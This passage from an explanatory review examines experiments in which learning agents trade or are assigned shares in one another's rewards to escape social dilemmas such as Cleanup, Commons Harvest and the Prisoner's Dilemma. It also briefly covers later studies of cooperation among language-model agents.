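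The agents ended up with about 40 per cent of their own reward and 60 per cent of the other's. Kölle and colleagues suggest that this split efficiently keeps the agents from returning to defection. But cooperation is already the better choice when agents retain 60 per cent of their own reward, and once both cooperate, each gets −1 whatever share they retain. They therefore gain nothing by choosing 40 per cent over 20 or 60. The figure of 40 could easily come from drift. Holdings that drifted evenly over the levels at which cooperation is the better choice, from 0 to 60 per cent, would average 30 per cent, and even drift over the full range would average 50. The figure could also reflect a margin of safety, because an agent gains 0.8 by cooperating at a retained share of 40 per cent but only 0.2 at 60 per cent, and a noisy learner detects the larger difference more reliably.

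Kölle and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated these runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably the learners escape mutual defection. The 20 runs mentioned in the workshop version are of its simulation of the trading equations. They also report no tests with other payoffs, although a smaller benefit from cooperating would raise the number of swaps the agents have to make by chance.

### A share chosen before each game of Cleanup

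In Cleanup, Kölle and colleagues moved all the trading to an extra step at the start of each episode. Each agent chooses how much of its own reward it wants to keep, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. The higher of the two numbers applies to both agents for the whole episode, so either agent can prevent sharing by asking for 100 per cent. If one asks for 40 per cent and the other for 80, each keeps 80 per cent of its own reward and gets 20 per cent of the other's.

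They compared this arrangement with three others: no shares, equal division and LIO, in which each agent trains a separate network to reward the others. They later repeated the comparison with a third agent on a larger map and added a common pool that agents could choose to join.

| Version | Two agents, 7×7 map | Three agents, 10×10 map |
|---|---|---|
| No shares | Very low reward | Very low reward, no cleaner |
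| LIO | One cleans, one picks | Reward does not rise, no cleaner |
| Equal division | One cleans, one picks | Stable roles within each run, but different roles in different runs |
| Share chosen before each episode | One cleans, one picks; joint reward about 11 | Stable roles; joint reward about 7 |
| Voluntary common pool | Not tested | Nobody learns to clean |

With two agents and a chosen share, the agent that starts in the river learned to clean and the other learned to pick apples. Waste removal rose and fell with the joint reward. Kölle and colleagues write that this reward "only reaches around 11" and that they cannot tell whether it is stable. They plot the rewards for LIO and equal division without giving the numbers, but the word "only" suggests that choosing shares did worse than at least one of them. Equal division gave a smoother learning curve than LIO.

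The starting positions make the division of labour much easier to find. If the river agent left for the field, it would probably arrive too late to pick any apples, so it gives up almost nothing by staying to clean. Even a small share of the other agent's apples therefore makes cleaning worthwhile. If the picker earned all 11 apples and each agent kept 80 per cent of its own reward, the cleaner would get 2.2. The game is a fair test of whether a learner can connect cleaning with apples that another agent picks later, but it provides little evidence about how large a share the cleaner needs when it would give up more reward by cleaning.

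A good result also doesn't mean that the agents found a good share. If both chose a number at random, the higher one would average 69 per cent, still leaving the cleaner almost a third of the picker's reward. The agents could therefore have learned to divide the work without learning anything about trading.

There is also some reason to doubt that the agents could learn to choose shares well in this design. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* explains why an ordinary learner has difficulty learning to give reward away. The learner looks for actions that raise its return within the current episode, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, usually spread over many episodes. The giver therefore loses reward at once and benefits much later, when nothing connects the benefit with the gift.

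In the Prisoner's Dilemma market, agents can see the current retained share, so a trained agent can react to a swap within the same episode. Kölle and colleagues describe an agent's observation in Cleanup as an image of the map and do not mention the agreed share. If the agents cannot see it, the cleaner behaves the same way whatever the share is, so the picker earns more in any given episode by asking for 100 per cent. After enough such episodes, the cleaner would have no reason to clean and the apples would run out. Both agents would then lose little by asking for lower shares again. This may be why the joint reward did not clearly settle.

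LIO avoids the delay by spreading each update over two episodes. The agents play the first episode, the recipients update their policies, and all the agents play the second. Each giver then adjusts its incentive network according to how the rewards it gave in the first episode changed its own return in the second.

The same paper also specifies how giving incentives affects the giver's reward, which later accounts describe differently. Recipients train their policies on the environment's reward plus any incentives they receive. Giving doesn't reduce the reward used to train the giver's policy, but the giver's incentive network trains on the environment's reward minus a penalty for the amount given. The agents' policies therefore train on more total reward than the environment supplies, so a fair comparison between LIO and reward shares has to count the apples collected.

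### Three agents

The three-agent game has the same bias in its layout. One agent starts in the river, one near the apples and one halfway between them. Only the workshop version describes these experiments in words. The 2023 paper plots the rewards and the waste removed but doesn't discuss them.

Without shares, the river agent cleaned less and less during training. In the last 10,000 of 50,000 episodes, the agents still had no recognisable strategy, and how much each one cleaned seemed to depend mostly on where it had started. When the agents chose a share before each episode, the river agent learned to clean. The starting positions were the same in both cases, so the claims on other agents' apples must have contributed to the difference.

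The retained share never settled, and Kölle and colleagues say that it looked like a random walk. They suggest that the agents may have needed more episodes, that any share within a certain range may have worked equally well, or that the agents may have been unable to find a suitable one. Under all three explanations, the agents cooperated without having learned which share to choose.

With three agents the highest number applies, so random requests would produce an average retained share of 79 per cent, and each of the other two agents would get about 10 per cent of an agent's reward. Setting the shares at random might well have produced the same division of labour. Kölle and colleagues did not test random shares or a retained share fixed at 80 per cent. Either control would have shown whether letting the agents choose added anything.

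Equal division produced less predictable roles. In five experiments, the river agent became the cleaner four times and an apple-picker once, while the agent in the middle picked apples three times and cleaned twice. With chosen shares, the roles were the same in every experiment. Small claims offer a simpler explanation for this consistency than trading does. An agent that keeps most of its own reward has a strong reason to pick apples if it starts near them, which leaves cleaning to the agent that starts in the river. Under equal division, an apple is worth the same to an agent whoever picks it, so all workable allocations of roles are equally good. Swapping the agents' starting positions during training would be a simple way to test this explanation.

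Kölle and colleagues call LIO's failure on this map puzzling and say it raises doubts about using the method with more than two agents or on more complicated maps. But this is one comparison, using one set of training parameters, on a map where the agents also have further to walk. The original LIO paper reports a near-optimal division of labour in Cleanup, and its formulation allows any number of agents. The failure in Kölle and colleagues' setup could come from the number of agents, the larger map or the tuning. Because the experiment changed the number of agents and the map together, the fall in joint reward from 11 to 7 does not measure the effect of adding an agent.

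### The pool that nobody cleaned for

In the last three-agent experiment, each agent decided before the episode whether to join a common reward pool. After each step, the environment divided the members' combined reward equally among them, while an agent outside the pool kept its own. Kölle and colleagues designed this version to test free-riding. For example, two agents might join the pool and one of them might clean, while the third stayed out and kept the full reward for the apples it picked.

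None of the agents learned to clean. This is the only negative result for chosen shares in Cleanup, and the 2023 paper leaves it out. The agents cooperate in every version of Cleanup with some form of reward sharing that the paper reports.

The size of the claims does not seem to explain the failure. Suppose the agents make their first choices at random, the river agent cleans, and the other two pick all the apples. In the pool, the river agent would get a third of the apples if everyone had joined, half of one picker's apples if only it and that picker had joined, and nothing otherwise, which averages 10.4 per cent of all the apples. When the agents name a retained share at random, the river agent's average is also 10.4 per cent. The average incentive to clean was therefore the same at the start, but cleaning emerged in only one case.

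The river agent would have had some claim in 37.5 per cent of the episodes with the pool, compared with 58 per cent when the agents named a share. This less regular incentive might make the connection between cleaning and reward harder for a learner to detect.

The two designs also differ in what an agent gains by refusing to share. In the pool, each picker would rather stay out and leave the other to support the cleaner. In the second design, if any agent asks to keep 100 per cent of its reward, nobody shares and the cleaner loses its whole incentive. This gives self-interested agents with some foresight a reason to share that they lack in the pool. It is uncertain whether these learners behaved as they did for that reason, since Kölle and colleagues do not report how often each agent joined the pool.

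The result also qualifies their remark that agents have no clear strategy for exploiting others through a share market. The remark holds for one-for-one swaps between two agents and for a share that applies to everyone. But when agents can opt out individually, they can exploit others by staying out and still collecting the benefit.

### Smartfactory and Refinery

Schmid and colleagues tested the shareholder market with 4, 8 and 16 agents in two games they designed. In Smartfactory, each agent's task is to visit a list of machines, and it gets a reward only after visiting all of them. After serving an agent, a machine is unavailable for 8 time steps. High-priority tasks bring a reward of 5, and the others bring 1. Total reward is therefore higher if agents with low-priority tasks let those with high-priority tasks go first, but the agents that wait gain nothing by doing so.

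Refinery has two types of agents. A refining agent can either consume a unit of raw resource for a reward of 0.02 or refine it. Only a consuming agent can consume the refined unit, for a reward of 5. Total reward is highest when every unit is refined, but a selfish refining agent consumes the raw resource because it gets no reward from refined units.

If the dividend is a proportion of reward, these numbers make the dilemmas very sensitive to small claims. A refiner that keeps all of its own reward gains by refining if it holds more than 0.4 per cent of the consumer that will take the refined unit, because 0.4 per cent of 5 is 0.02. Even if only one unit in eight went to a consumer in which it held a share, 3.2 per cent would be enough. In Smartfactory, an agent with a minor task that keeps its whole reward would need more than 20 per cent of an urgent agent's reward before it would give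 way, assuming that whichever goes second loses the same amount of time. Refinery is therefore mainly a test of whether agents acquire any claims at all, while the size of the claim matters more in Smartfactory.

Schmid and colleagues trained agents with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table, and PPO, an actor-critic method that keeps each policy update small. They ran each algorithm without a market, with the shareholder market, and with the action market, in which agents pay each other for specific actions. As a further baseline, they used MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic with access to all agents' behaviour during training. They averaged the total reward over 20 independent runs and plotted it for 8 and 16 agents.

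In every setting, a version with one of the two markets achieved the best result. Learners without a market never did better than the outcome expected from selfish play. MADDPG also fell short of the best market version, although its critics have far more information than independent learners do. This suggests the agents needed different incentives, not just better information, as the argument for reward shares predicts.

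But this finding is about the better of two markets, so it does not mean that the shareholder market beat every baseline with both algorithms. Agents do not trade shares in the other market, the action market. DQN did better with the markets than PPO did, and PPO did noticeably worse with the action market than with the shareholder market. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to the action market's larger set of actions, which a learner has to explore.

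*Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system*, a 2022 paper by Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid, addresses this exploration problem in a market where agents assign incoming jobs to processor cores rather than trade claims on each other's rewards. When one learner made all of an agent's decisions, the number of possible choices grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Splitting each agent into several independent subunits made the growth linear and improved the results. Nobody seems to have tried this in a shareholder market, where separate subunits could handle trading and behaviour.

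The main gap in the Smartfactory and Refinery experiments is the lack of a comparison with team reward. Schmid and colleagues compare trading agents only with agents that keep all of their own reward, so the improvement could come entirely from sharing reward, regardless of how the agents distributed the shares. Team reward is simple to set up and adds no actions to explore, but with 16 agents it gives each one a very noisy signal, because most of an agent's reward then depends on what the others do. It could have done better or worse than the market, and testing it would have helped a designer choose between them.

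Agents may also have accumulated shares with little deliberate choice. Schmid and colleagues describe no way to return a purchased share, so shares only accumulate during an episode. If 8 agents acted at random, each would buy a share from any given other agent about once every 32 steps, so exploration alone could soon connect most of the group. As in Cleanup, a version with randomly assigned shares would show how much the agents' own decisions contributed.

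### When dividends are too large

Schmid and colleagues also varied the dividend in the shareholder market and the price in the action market. They broke down the total reward by whether agents had high-priority or low-priority tasks, and compared each result with the best attainable one. At every dividend and price they tested, the outcome was closer to the best with a market than without. But in the shareholder market, higher dividends made the outcome less efficient and moved reward from agents with high-priority tasks to those with low-priority tasks. Both effects were much weaker in the action market.

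The decline in efficiency is surprising at first because, under the first claim, larger shares make cooperation more attractive. Schmid and colleagues call it interesting but don't explain it. One possible cause is that an agent can owe dividends to many shareholders at once, since sellers accept every buyer and Schmid and colleagues state no limit on how many agents can hold a share in the same seller. In a group of 16, an agent could have 15 shareholders. If each were entitled to 10 per cent of its reward, it would owe 150 per cent. It would then keep nothing from completing its own task, and its debts would carry over to its next reward.

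A transfer matrix rules this out, but a similar problem can still occur. As with a complete swap in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent in Smartfactory that had exchanged nearly all of its reward might ignore its own losses and keep stepping aside when it should finish its task.

The action market is less exposed because an agent that buys cooperation in one step owes nothing from its earnings in the next. The experiment gives designers a reason to keep dividends small in a market without a cap, although Schmid and colleagues do not say how large dividends must be before they cause harm.

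### Language-model agents

No one appears to have published a replication of either set of experiments as of October 2026. In the closest later work, *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025), agents learned how much reward to put into shared pools, but each agent set its own proportions and did not trade with others.

Many recent studies of cooperation use language models as the agents, which read a text description of the game and usually choose their actions without further training. None of these studies seems to have let the agents trade reward shares either, though the problem that shares address does occur among them. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) places five copies of a model in a variant of Cleanup and quotes the lessons the agents wrote for themselves after each trial. In one trial with GPT-6 Luna, an agent noted that it had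 eaten 39 apples without entering the river. Another had removed waste from 49 cells, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and eaten nothing. A 20 per cent share in the first agent's reward alone would have given the second the equivalent of 7.8 apples.

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) tries another remedy, in which self-interested language-model agents negotiate transfers according to how much each contributed. In its example, one agent bears a cost of 1 so that another can earn 10, and the second pays the first 5.5, leaving both with 4.5. This payment covers one piece of work, whereas a share would also give the first agent part of whatever the second earned later. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four cooperation mechanisms, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists as repetition, reputation, mediation and contracting. All four have strong theoretical guarantees,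 but their effectiveness differed sharply in practice. The effectiveness of a share market, which has weaker guarantees, could also vary in practice.

Bonuses for helpful actions have also worked with some models. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Agents neither lost nor gained anything by sending information, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed. When a program answered all requests automatically, they reached 95 per cent, so the shortfall came largely from agents that did not send what others had asked for. A small bonus for each truthful message improved cooperation in models with this problem. In theory, a reward share of any size would also improve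 cooperation, because the sender would gain a little from every task it helped to complete. Reward shares would be easy to test in this setting.

The most relevant experiment gives agents a share of joint profits without letting them trade it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a two-agent game on Holmstrom's theory of teams. An agent can answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or pay a cost k to discover a hidden danger in its partner's task and warn it. A warning leads to team success, which is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a proportion α of that. Warning the partner therefore pays if

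α > 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needs a share of more than 45 per cent. The partner followed a script, so the agent could be certain that a warning would help. Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine costs and a range of shares.

Three models switched at close to the predicted share. The average error was 1.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.4 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never paid for the information when its share was slightly too small to make the warning worthwhile, and always paid when the share was slightly larger than necessary. A share of the right size can thus immediately change what some language models do, without the long training that the agents in Cleanup needed. However, the models knew the payoffs in advance and did not have to discover what a share was worth or persuade anyone to give one up.

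Claude Fable 5, by contrast, paid for the information in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus did the same in 46.3 per cent of such decisions, despite its accurate switching point. In explaining their choices, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. If agents like these traded shares and then cooperated, the shares might not be the reason, so an experimenter would first have to measure how the agents behave without shares.

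## Shares fixed in advance or learned without trading

Agents that trade shares must learn both which shares to hold and how to behave once they hold them. When they fail, it is hard to tell which task they failed at. A designer can study how agents behave with given shares by setting the shares for them. Kölle and colleagues did this in Cleanup by dividing rewards equally among two and three agents, but they tested only equal shares. Other researchers have tested a range of share sizes in larger groups, or let a learning rule adjust the shares during training.

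### Measuring the self-interest level by training

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the self-interest level of Markov games by training agents at one retained share after another. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments:

- **Commons Harvest** has seven agents and six patches of apples. Each apple is worth 1 to the agent that picks it. The more apples a patch still has, the faster it regrows, but an empty patch never recovers.
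- **Clean Up** is a seven-agent version of Cleanup. Apples stop growing when pollution in the river reaches 40 per cent.
- **Externality Mushrooms** has five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among all the agents, and a blue one gives 3 divided among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones.

Each agent trained its own neural network with PPO. Each training stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and the experimenters repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

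Training had two phases. In the first, agents kept all of their own rewards while the group grew from one agent to its full size. This taught them how the environment works and, where selfishness earned more reward, to be selfish. In the second, the full group kept training as the experimenters lowered the retained share in nine steps. Each step was defined by the ratio of the share an agent kept of its own reward to the share it received of each other agent's. The ratio began at 20:1 and ended at 1:1, which is team reward. For seven agents, the retained share fell from 0.77 to 0.14.

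Starting with selfish agents makes the test more demanding, because agents that abandon selfish behaviour once their retained share is low enough would probably also have reached cooperation from easier starting points. Such a result is about as close as a training experiment can come to showing that cooperation is dominant.

The experimenters then found the retained share with the highest mean collective reward and compared the others with it using Dunnett's test, a statistical test for comparing several means with a single reference. The self-interest level is the largest retained share whose mean was not significantly worse than the best, with a cut-off of p = 0.1. These are the mean collective rewards near the threshold:

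| Retained share | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | Not listed |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | Not listed | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues estimated the level at between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. They found no level for Externality Mushrooms because it turned out not to be a social dilemma.

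The jump from 295 to 540 in Commons Harvest reflects how that game collapses. During the first phase, groups of up to four agents kept the patches alive in all five runs. Groups of five or more stripped them, since an agent gets the whole benefit of the last apple but bears only a fraction of the loss when the patch dies. At a retained share of 0.46, the standard deviation across runs was 231, larger than the mean of 208. Two runs near 500 and three near zero would give roughly those figures. By 0.29, all five runs had recovered and the standard deviation was down to 45. The mean of 295 therefore probably combines runs at very different stages of recovery, and few runs may have earned close to 295.

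Results in Clean Up improved more gradually, and agents with a retained share of 0.33 already earned 79 per cent of the best result. In a recording made before the agents exchanged any reward, three of them clean the river at the start, leave as soon as apples appear, and return only when the apples run out. In a later recording, one of the three cleans full-time, picks no apples, and gets all its reward from its shares in the others' rewards.

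The difference between the two games' estimated levels depends on the cut-off chosen for the p-value. In Clean Up, the p-value at a retained share of 0.29 was 0.06. That share would have passed under the more common cut-off of 0.05, giving Clean Up the same estimated level as Commons Harvest.

The ratios also roughly indicate how severe each dilemma is. In a simple game where an agent cooperates by giving up a reward of c to bring the others a total of b, the ratio at the threshold is exactly b/c. Commons Harvest therefore resembles a game in which giving up one apple brings the others between 2.5 and 3 apples in total. For Clean Up, the range is 2 to 2.5.

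### A dilemma that was only a learning problem

In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total reward. To investigate, Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish policies in different proportions and measured what each kind earned. Total reward was highest with one selfish agent, which violates their requirement that cooperating always raise welfare. However, an agent generally earned more by choosing the cooperative policy.

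With five agents, eating a green mushroom gives the eater a reward of only 0.4, compared with 1 for a red one. But each mushroom eaten makes more of its colour grow, and the eater gets another 0.4 whenever any agent eats one of the new green ones. Agents that trained in the full group from the start missed this delayed benefit and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began training alone found it more easily, because a lone agent gets the full 2 from a green mushroom.

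A group of selfish learners can earn low rewards even when their interests hardly conflict, because they learn poorly. An experimenter who saw only the low rewards might wrongly conclude that the agents needed shares in one another's rewards rather than a better learning method.

### Lower shares came with more training

Each stage of the second phase started with the previous stage's policies. The agents in Commons Harvest had exchanged rewards for 36,000 episodes by the end of training at 0.33, and for 45,000 by the end of training at 0.29. If leaving the collapsed state depends partly on luck, the extra 9,000 episodes could have let the remaining runs recover even if the shares had not changed.

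A further experiment by Willis and colleagues partly addresses this. They put policies trained alone straight into the full group and held the retained share constant at one of four values: 1, a value slightly above the estimated range, the self-interest level, or 1/n. Agents that kept all their reward never learned to cooperate, so training without shares was not enough.

However, agents slightly above the estimated range also learned to cooperate, only more slowly. This makes it harder to treat the jump between 0.33 and 0.29 as a sharp threshold, since the agents at 0.33 may have just needed more time. Another explanation, from Willis and colleagues, is that agents trained alone reach cooperation more easily because they have not yet settled into a selfish equilibrium with others, though above the estimated range they could still fall into one.

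A direct control would train one copy of the selfish seven-agent policies at 0.33 and another at 0.29 for the same number of episodes. Without this control, the evidence that shares change behaviour is much stronger than the evidence for the exact size required. Willis and colleagues say that longer training or more seeds might change the estimates slightly.

### Lazy agents

In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the agents with constant shares did best at the self-interest level. They did worse under team reward, although it gives each agent an even stronger incentive to raise the others' rewards.

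The likely cause is the difficulty of credit assignment, which means working out which actions produced a reward. Under team reward with seven agents, each apple raises an agent's reward by a seventh of the apple's value, no matter who picks it. If the agents' own rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the standard deviation in an agent's reward due to its own apples is only 0.41 times that due to everyone else's. At a retained share of 0.29, the two are about equal.

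An agent that can barely detect its own contribution may become a "lazy agent". It does little or nothing, but its reward still rises whenever the others do well, so its learning algorithm gets no clear signal to change its policy. Trying something new may even interfere with the others and lower the shared reward. A lazy agent looks like a free-rider, but its incentives are sound, and a larger share of the others' rewards would make its own contribution even harder to detect.

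One remedy is to start with small claims on other agents' rewards and increase them. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, did this with a setting called team spirit. Its designers raised the setting by hand during training, which lowered each agent's share of its own reward from 0.76 to 0.20. The second phase of the Willis experiments changes the shares in a similar way.

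Pooling rewards also leaves some coordination problems unsolved. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone on the map earned more than the combined total of seven agents trained with team reward. Because they shared the reward, all seven would have been better off if six had stood idle in an empty corner while one harvested, but they did not learn to do this.

### The price of anarchy

Willis and colleagues kept the shares equal and changed them on a fixed schedule. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents adjust their own shares during training. Their method tries to reduce the price of anarchy, a measure of how much a group can lose when its members act selfishly. They work with losses, which are simply negative rewards:

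price of anarchy = (highest total loss in any Nash equilibrium) / (lowest possible total loss)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kölle and colleagues used, the agents lose a total of 4 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, so the price of anarchy is 2. If the agents swap 40 per cent of their rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium and the price of anarchy falls to 1, its lowest possible value.

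In another example, four drivers choose between two routes, and each needs 65 minutes when they split evenly. A new shortcut then opens. Taking it always saves a driver time if the others don't change their routes, so all four take it, and the congestion raises everyone's journey time to 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, and the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

Adding a constant to every loss changes the price of anarchy but not the self-interest level. If each burglar in the Prisoner's Dilemma had to serve ten more years whatever happened, the price of anarchy would fall from 2 to 24/22, or about 1.09.

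### How D3C adjusts the shares

To calculate the price of anarchy, an agent would need to know the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome, which is impractical in most games. Gemp and colleagues therefore define a local version that considers only the short line between the agents' current policies and their policies after the next learning step.

They derive an upper limit for this local price from earlier theory on smooth games, in which there is a bound on how much one player can affect the others. Each agent i has its own estimate,

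ρᵢ = 1 + Δt × max(0, d/dt log fᵢ + ‖∇fᵢ‖² / (μ̄fᵢ))

and the largest of these estimates is the limit for the group. Here fᵢ is the agent's loss after transfers, and Δt is the size of the learning step. The first term inside the brackets is the rate at which that loss is growing, in proportion to its size. The second measures how steeply the loss changes with the agent's own policy, and it becomes negligible if the designer picks a large value for the constant μ̄. Ignoring it, an agent whose loss is falling has an estimate of exactly 1. If its loss rises from 2 to 2.02 in one step, its estimate is about 1.01.

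The transfers follow a loss-mixing matrix, which is another name for a transfer matrix. Each agent controls its own row, so it decides how much of its loss to keep. In most experiments, each agent began by keeping 99 per cent of its own loss.

After subtracting 1 from each estimate, the largest cannot exceed the sum of them all, so each agent can work on its own. It adjusts its row to lower its own estimate while adjusting its policy to lower its loss after transfers. An optional penalty pulls its row back towards keeping everything. For games with negative losses, Gemp and colleagues drop the logarithm and replace the second term with a constant, ε.

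The exact version requires each agent to calculate how its loss responds to every other agent's learning. A reinforcement learner usually can't do this, so it experiments instead:

1. The agent makes a small random change to its row.
2. It keeps this change for a random number of training steps.
3. It compares its average return with the average from the previous trial.
4. If its return fell, it moves its original row in the opposite direction to the change. Otherwise it leaves the row alone.

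Agents have to share their rewards with one another, but not their policies.

Gemp and colleagues compare the way D3C adjusts shares to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. D3C responds to whether results are improving rather than to how good they are.

The likeness is weaker in the larger experiments, where agents seldom followed the "stay" half of the rule. For Coins and Cleanup, the listed ε is 100, so an agent leaves its row alone only if its average return rose by more than 100 per training step, which must be rare. After almost every trial, it moves away from the change it tried, and it moves further if its return fell. Since the changes are random, these moves should average out to an ordinary search for better returns.

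### What D3C achieved

In the first experiments, agents used exact gradients, and Gemp and colleagues could compare their total loss with the lowest possible one. This table gives the ratio of the two, so 1 is the best result:

| Game | Agents | Selfish learners | With D3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic with the shortcut | 4 | 1.23 | Close to 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 1.11 | 1 |
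| Prisoner's Dilemma, stronger conflict | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Each D3C figure comes from 1,000 runs. D3C also shortened journeys on average in 1,000 randomly generated road networks with Braess's paradox.

They then tried the trial-and-error version in games that needed reinforcement learning. In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two agents around a table. Moving costs an agent 0.01 and being next to the predator costs it 1, but the threatened agent can escape only if the other one moves out of its way. With D3C, the agents came close to the highest possible total over 1,000 runs. In the two-player Coin Game, the agents also approached the best total, but in one run they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins and then cooperated again. Their retained shares rose while they were defecting. Similar switching appeared under various settings.

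In five-agent Cleanup, D3C raised both the total and individual rewards above those of selfish learners. With team reward instead, two agents always cleaned and three picked apples. The D3C agents took turns, so each collected some apples.

Gemp and colleagues tested the restricted version of Cleanup from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, the source of the small map that Kölle and colleagues used. Contrary to the original paper, they found that ordinary selfish actor-critic learners reached the maximum total reward without any sharing. The very low rewards that Kölle and colleagues found without shares may therefore depend partly on the learning algorithm or its settings, and not only on the agents' incentives.

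D3C can also learn who should share with whom, so that teams form without anyone assigning them. In a simulated election, two parties had two candidates each, and attacks on a fellow candidate hurt the whole party. After 1,000 training steps, each candidate kept about 46 per cent of its own loss, gave about 46 per cent to its party colleague and gave 4 per cent to each rival.

Because the method looks only one step ahead, it can miss better outcomes further away. Gemp and colleagues give an example with two agents that already share everything equally. From random starting points, the agents settle on a total loss of −0.75 three times in seven, although a lower loss of −1 is possible. In HarvestPatch, where agents must avoid exhausting patches of apples, D3C improved on selfish learning only slowly.

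### Whether a self-interested agent would use D3C

Gemp and colleagues do not claim that it always would. They cite an economic theorem that no mechanism can guarantee efficient outcomes, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and stable behaviour all at once. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget. Their case for participation is that agents start out almost entirely selfish, that the penalty discourages sharing without a reason, and that agents ended up better off in the experiments. The penalty can't have contributed much because its weight was zero or close to zero.

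D3C gave better results, but in most of the experiments every agent used it, and a group can benefit from a rule that each member would prefer to ignore. Gemp and colleagues consider mixed groups in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player decides separately how far to cooperate with each of the others. If five of ten players use D3C and five always defect, their formulas give a loss of 8.2 for each D3C player and 9.8 for each defector. A defector that switched to D3C would reduce its loss to about 8.17, so in this game a self-interested player has good reason to adopt the rule.

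This advantage exists because the D3C players can cooperate with one another and still defect against everyone else. In Cleanup, agents that clean the river can't stop a free-rider from eating the apples, so an agent may well do better by not using D3C while the others do.

Which loss an agent tries to minimise also matters. D3C judges a row by the agent's loss after transfers. If the agents really pay one another, each one ends up bearing this loss, so a self-interested agent should care about it. If the matrix only changes what the agents are trained to care about, as built-in altruism does, each agent still bears its original loss. Gemp and colleagues tried having agents adjust their rows to reduce their original losses. This worked with two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed with three, five and ten.

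Real payments raise a different problem, because an agent controls its own row and can hand part of its loss to another agent that cannot refuse. A purely selfish driver in the traffic game would immediately hand over its whole journey time. D3C agents avoid this only because they follow the rule. Gemp and colleagues recognise that a real market would need a negotiation stage in which agents could decline.

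They also tested the reverse arrangement, in which agents chose whose losses to take on. It made little progress in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Sharing with neighbours and at random

In large groups, an agent may affect only the few agents near it. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) let each agent divide its reward between itself and its neighbours, and revise the division as conditions changed. Learned shares did better than fixed shares or none. In a game where 20 agents could eat food or attack one another, the average reward per step was 0.86 with learned shares, 0.71 with fixed shares and 0.66 with none. With 36 traffic lights, cars waited at an average of 0.58 red lights per junction with learned shares, 0.80 with fixed shares and 0.78 with none. However, the part of each agent that set its shares was trained to maximise the whole group's reward, so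 it gained nothing by keeping more for the agent.

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) uses shares only during training. Before each episode, Baker drew a new transfer matrix at random and gave each agent a noisy view of it, so agents often had to judge from behaviour who was on their side. When tested in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no sharing, the agents cooperated with each other and defected against an opponent that always defected. Agents trained in teams with equal shares and no uncertainty never learned to do this. Reward shares can therefore affect behaviour even after they are removed, at least when agents have trained under many different sharing arrangements.

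### What a market would still have to do

The results with imposed and learned shares make the argument's first claim, that large enough shares make cooperation worthwhile, more credible for learning agents in complicated games. They also support part of the third claim. Groups of up to seven agents learned to cooperate in dilemmas once they held suitable shares, even after they had learned to be selfish. The trading is therefore a plausible cause when a share market fails in a game of this kind.

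No agent in these experiments had to persuade another to accept a share. Willis and colleagues set the shares themselves, and Baker drew them at random. Yi and colleagues' agents chose shares for the good of the group, and D3C agents could impose transfers on others. These experiments therefore provide no evidence for the second claim, that self-interested agents will acquire the shares they need.

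The measured levels give an idea of how much trading a market would need. At a retained share of 0.29, each of the seven agents in Commons Harvest gives nearly 12 per cent of its reward to each of the other six. To reach this point through equal swaps, all 21 pairs would have to trade. At 0.33, each pair would already have swapped about 11 per cent of their rewards, but the mean reward was only 295. Even if longer training would have raised that figure, the agents would have to make many trades before they saw a reliable benefit. In Clean Up the reward rose more gradually, which might encourage traders earlier.

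A smaller experiment could connect the two kinds of research by starting with seven cooperating agents at the measured self-interest level and letting each agent decide before every episode whether to stay in the agreement. The agents would not have to find the right shares or a fair price, so the experiment would test only whether they choose to keep shares that already work.

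## Whose interest the shareholders serve

The argument's last claim is that what serves the agents holding shares also serves the common interest. Most of the experiments measured success by the agents' total reward, which excludes effects on anyone else. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two burglars get the shortest combined sentence if both stay silent, but that may not be in the interest of the people they robbed.

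### Two firms and their customers

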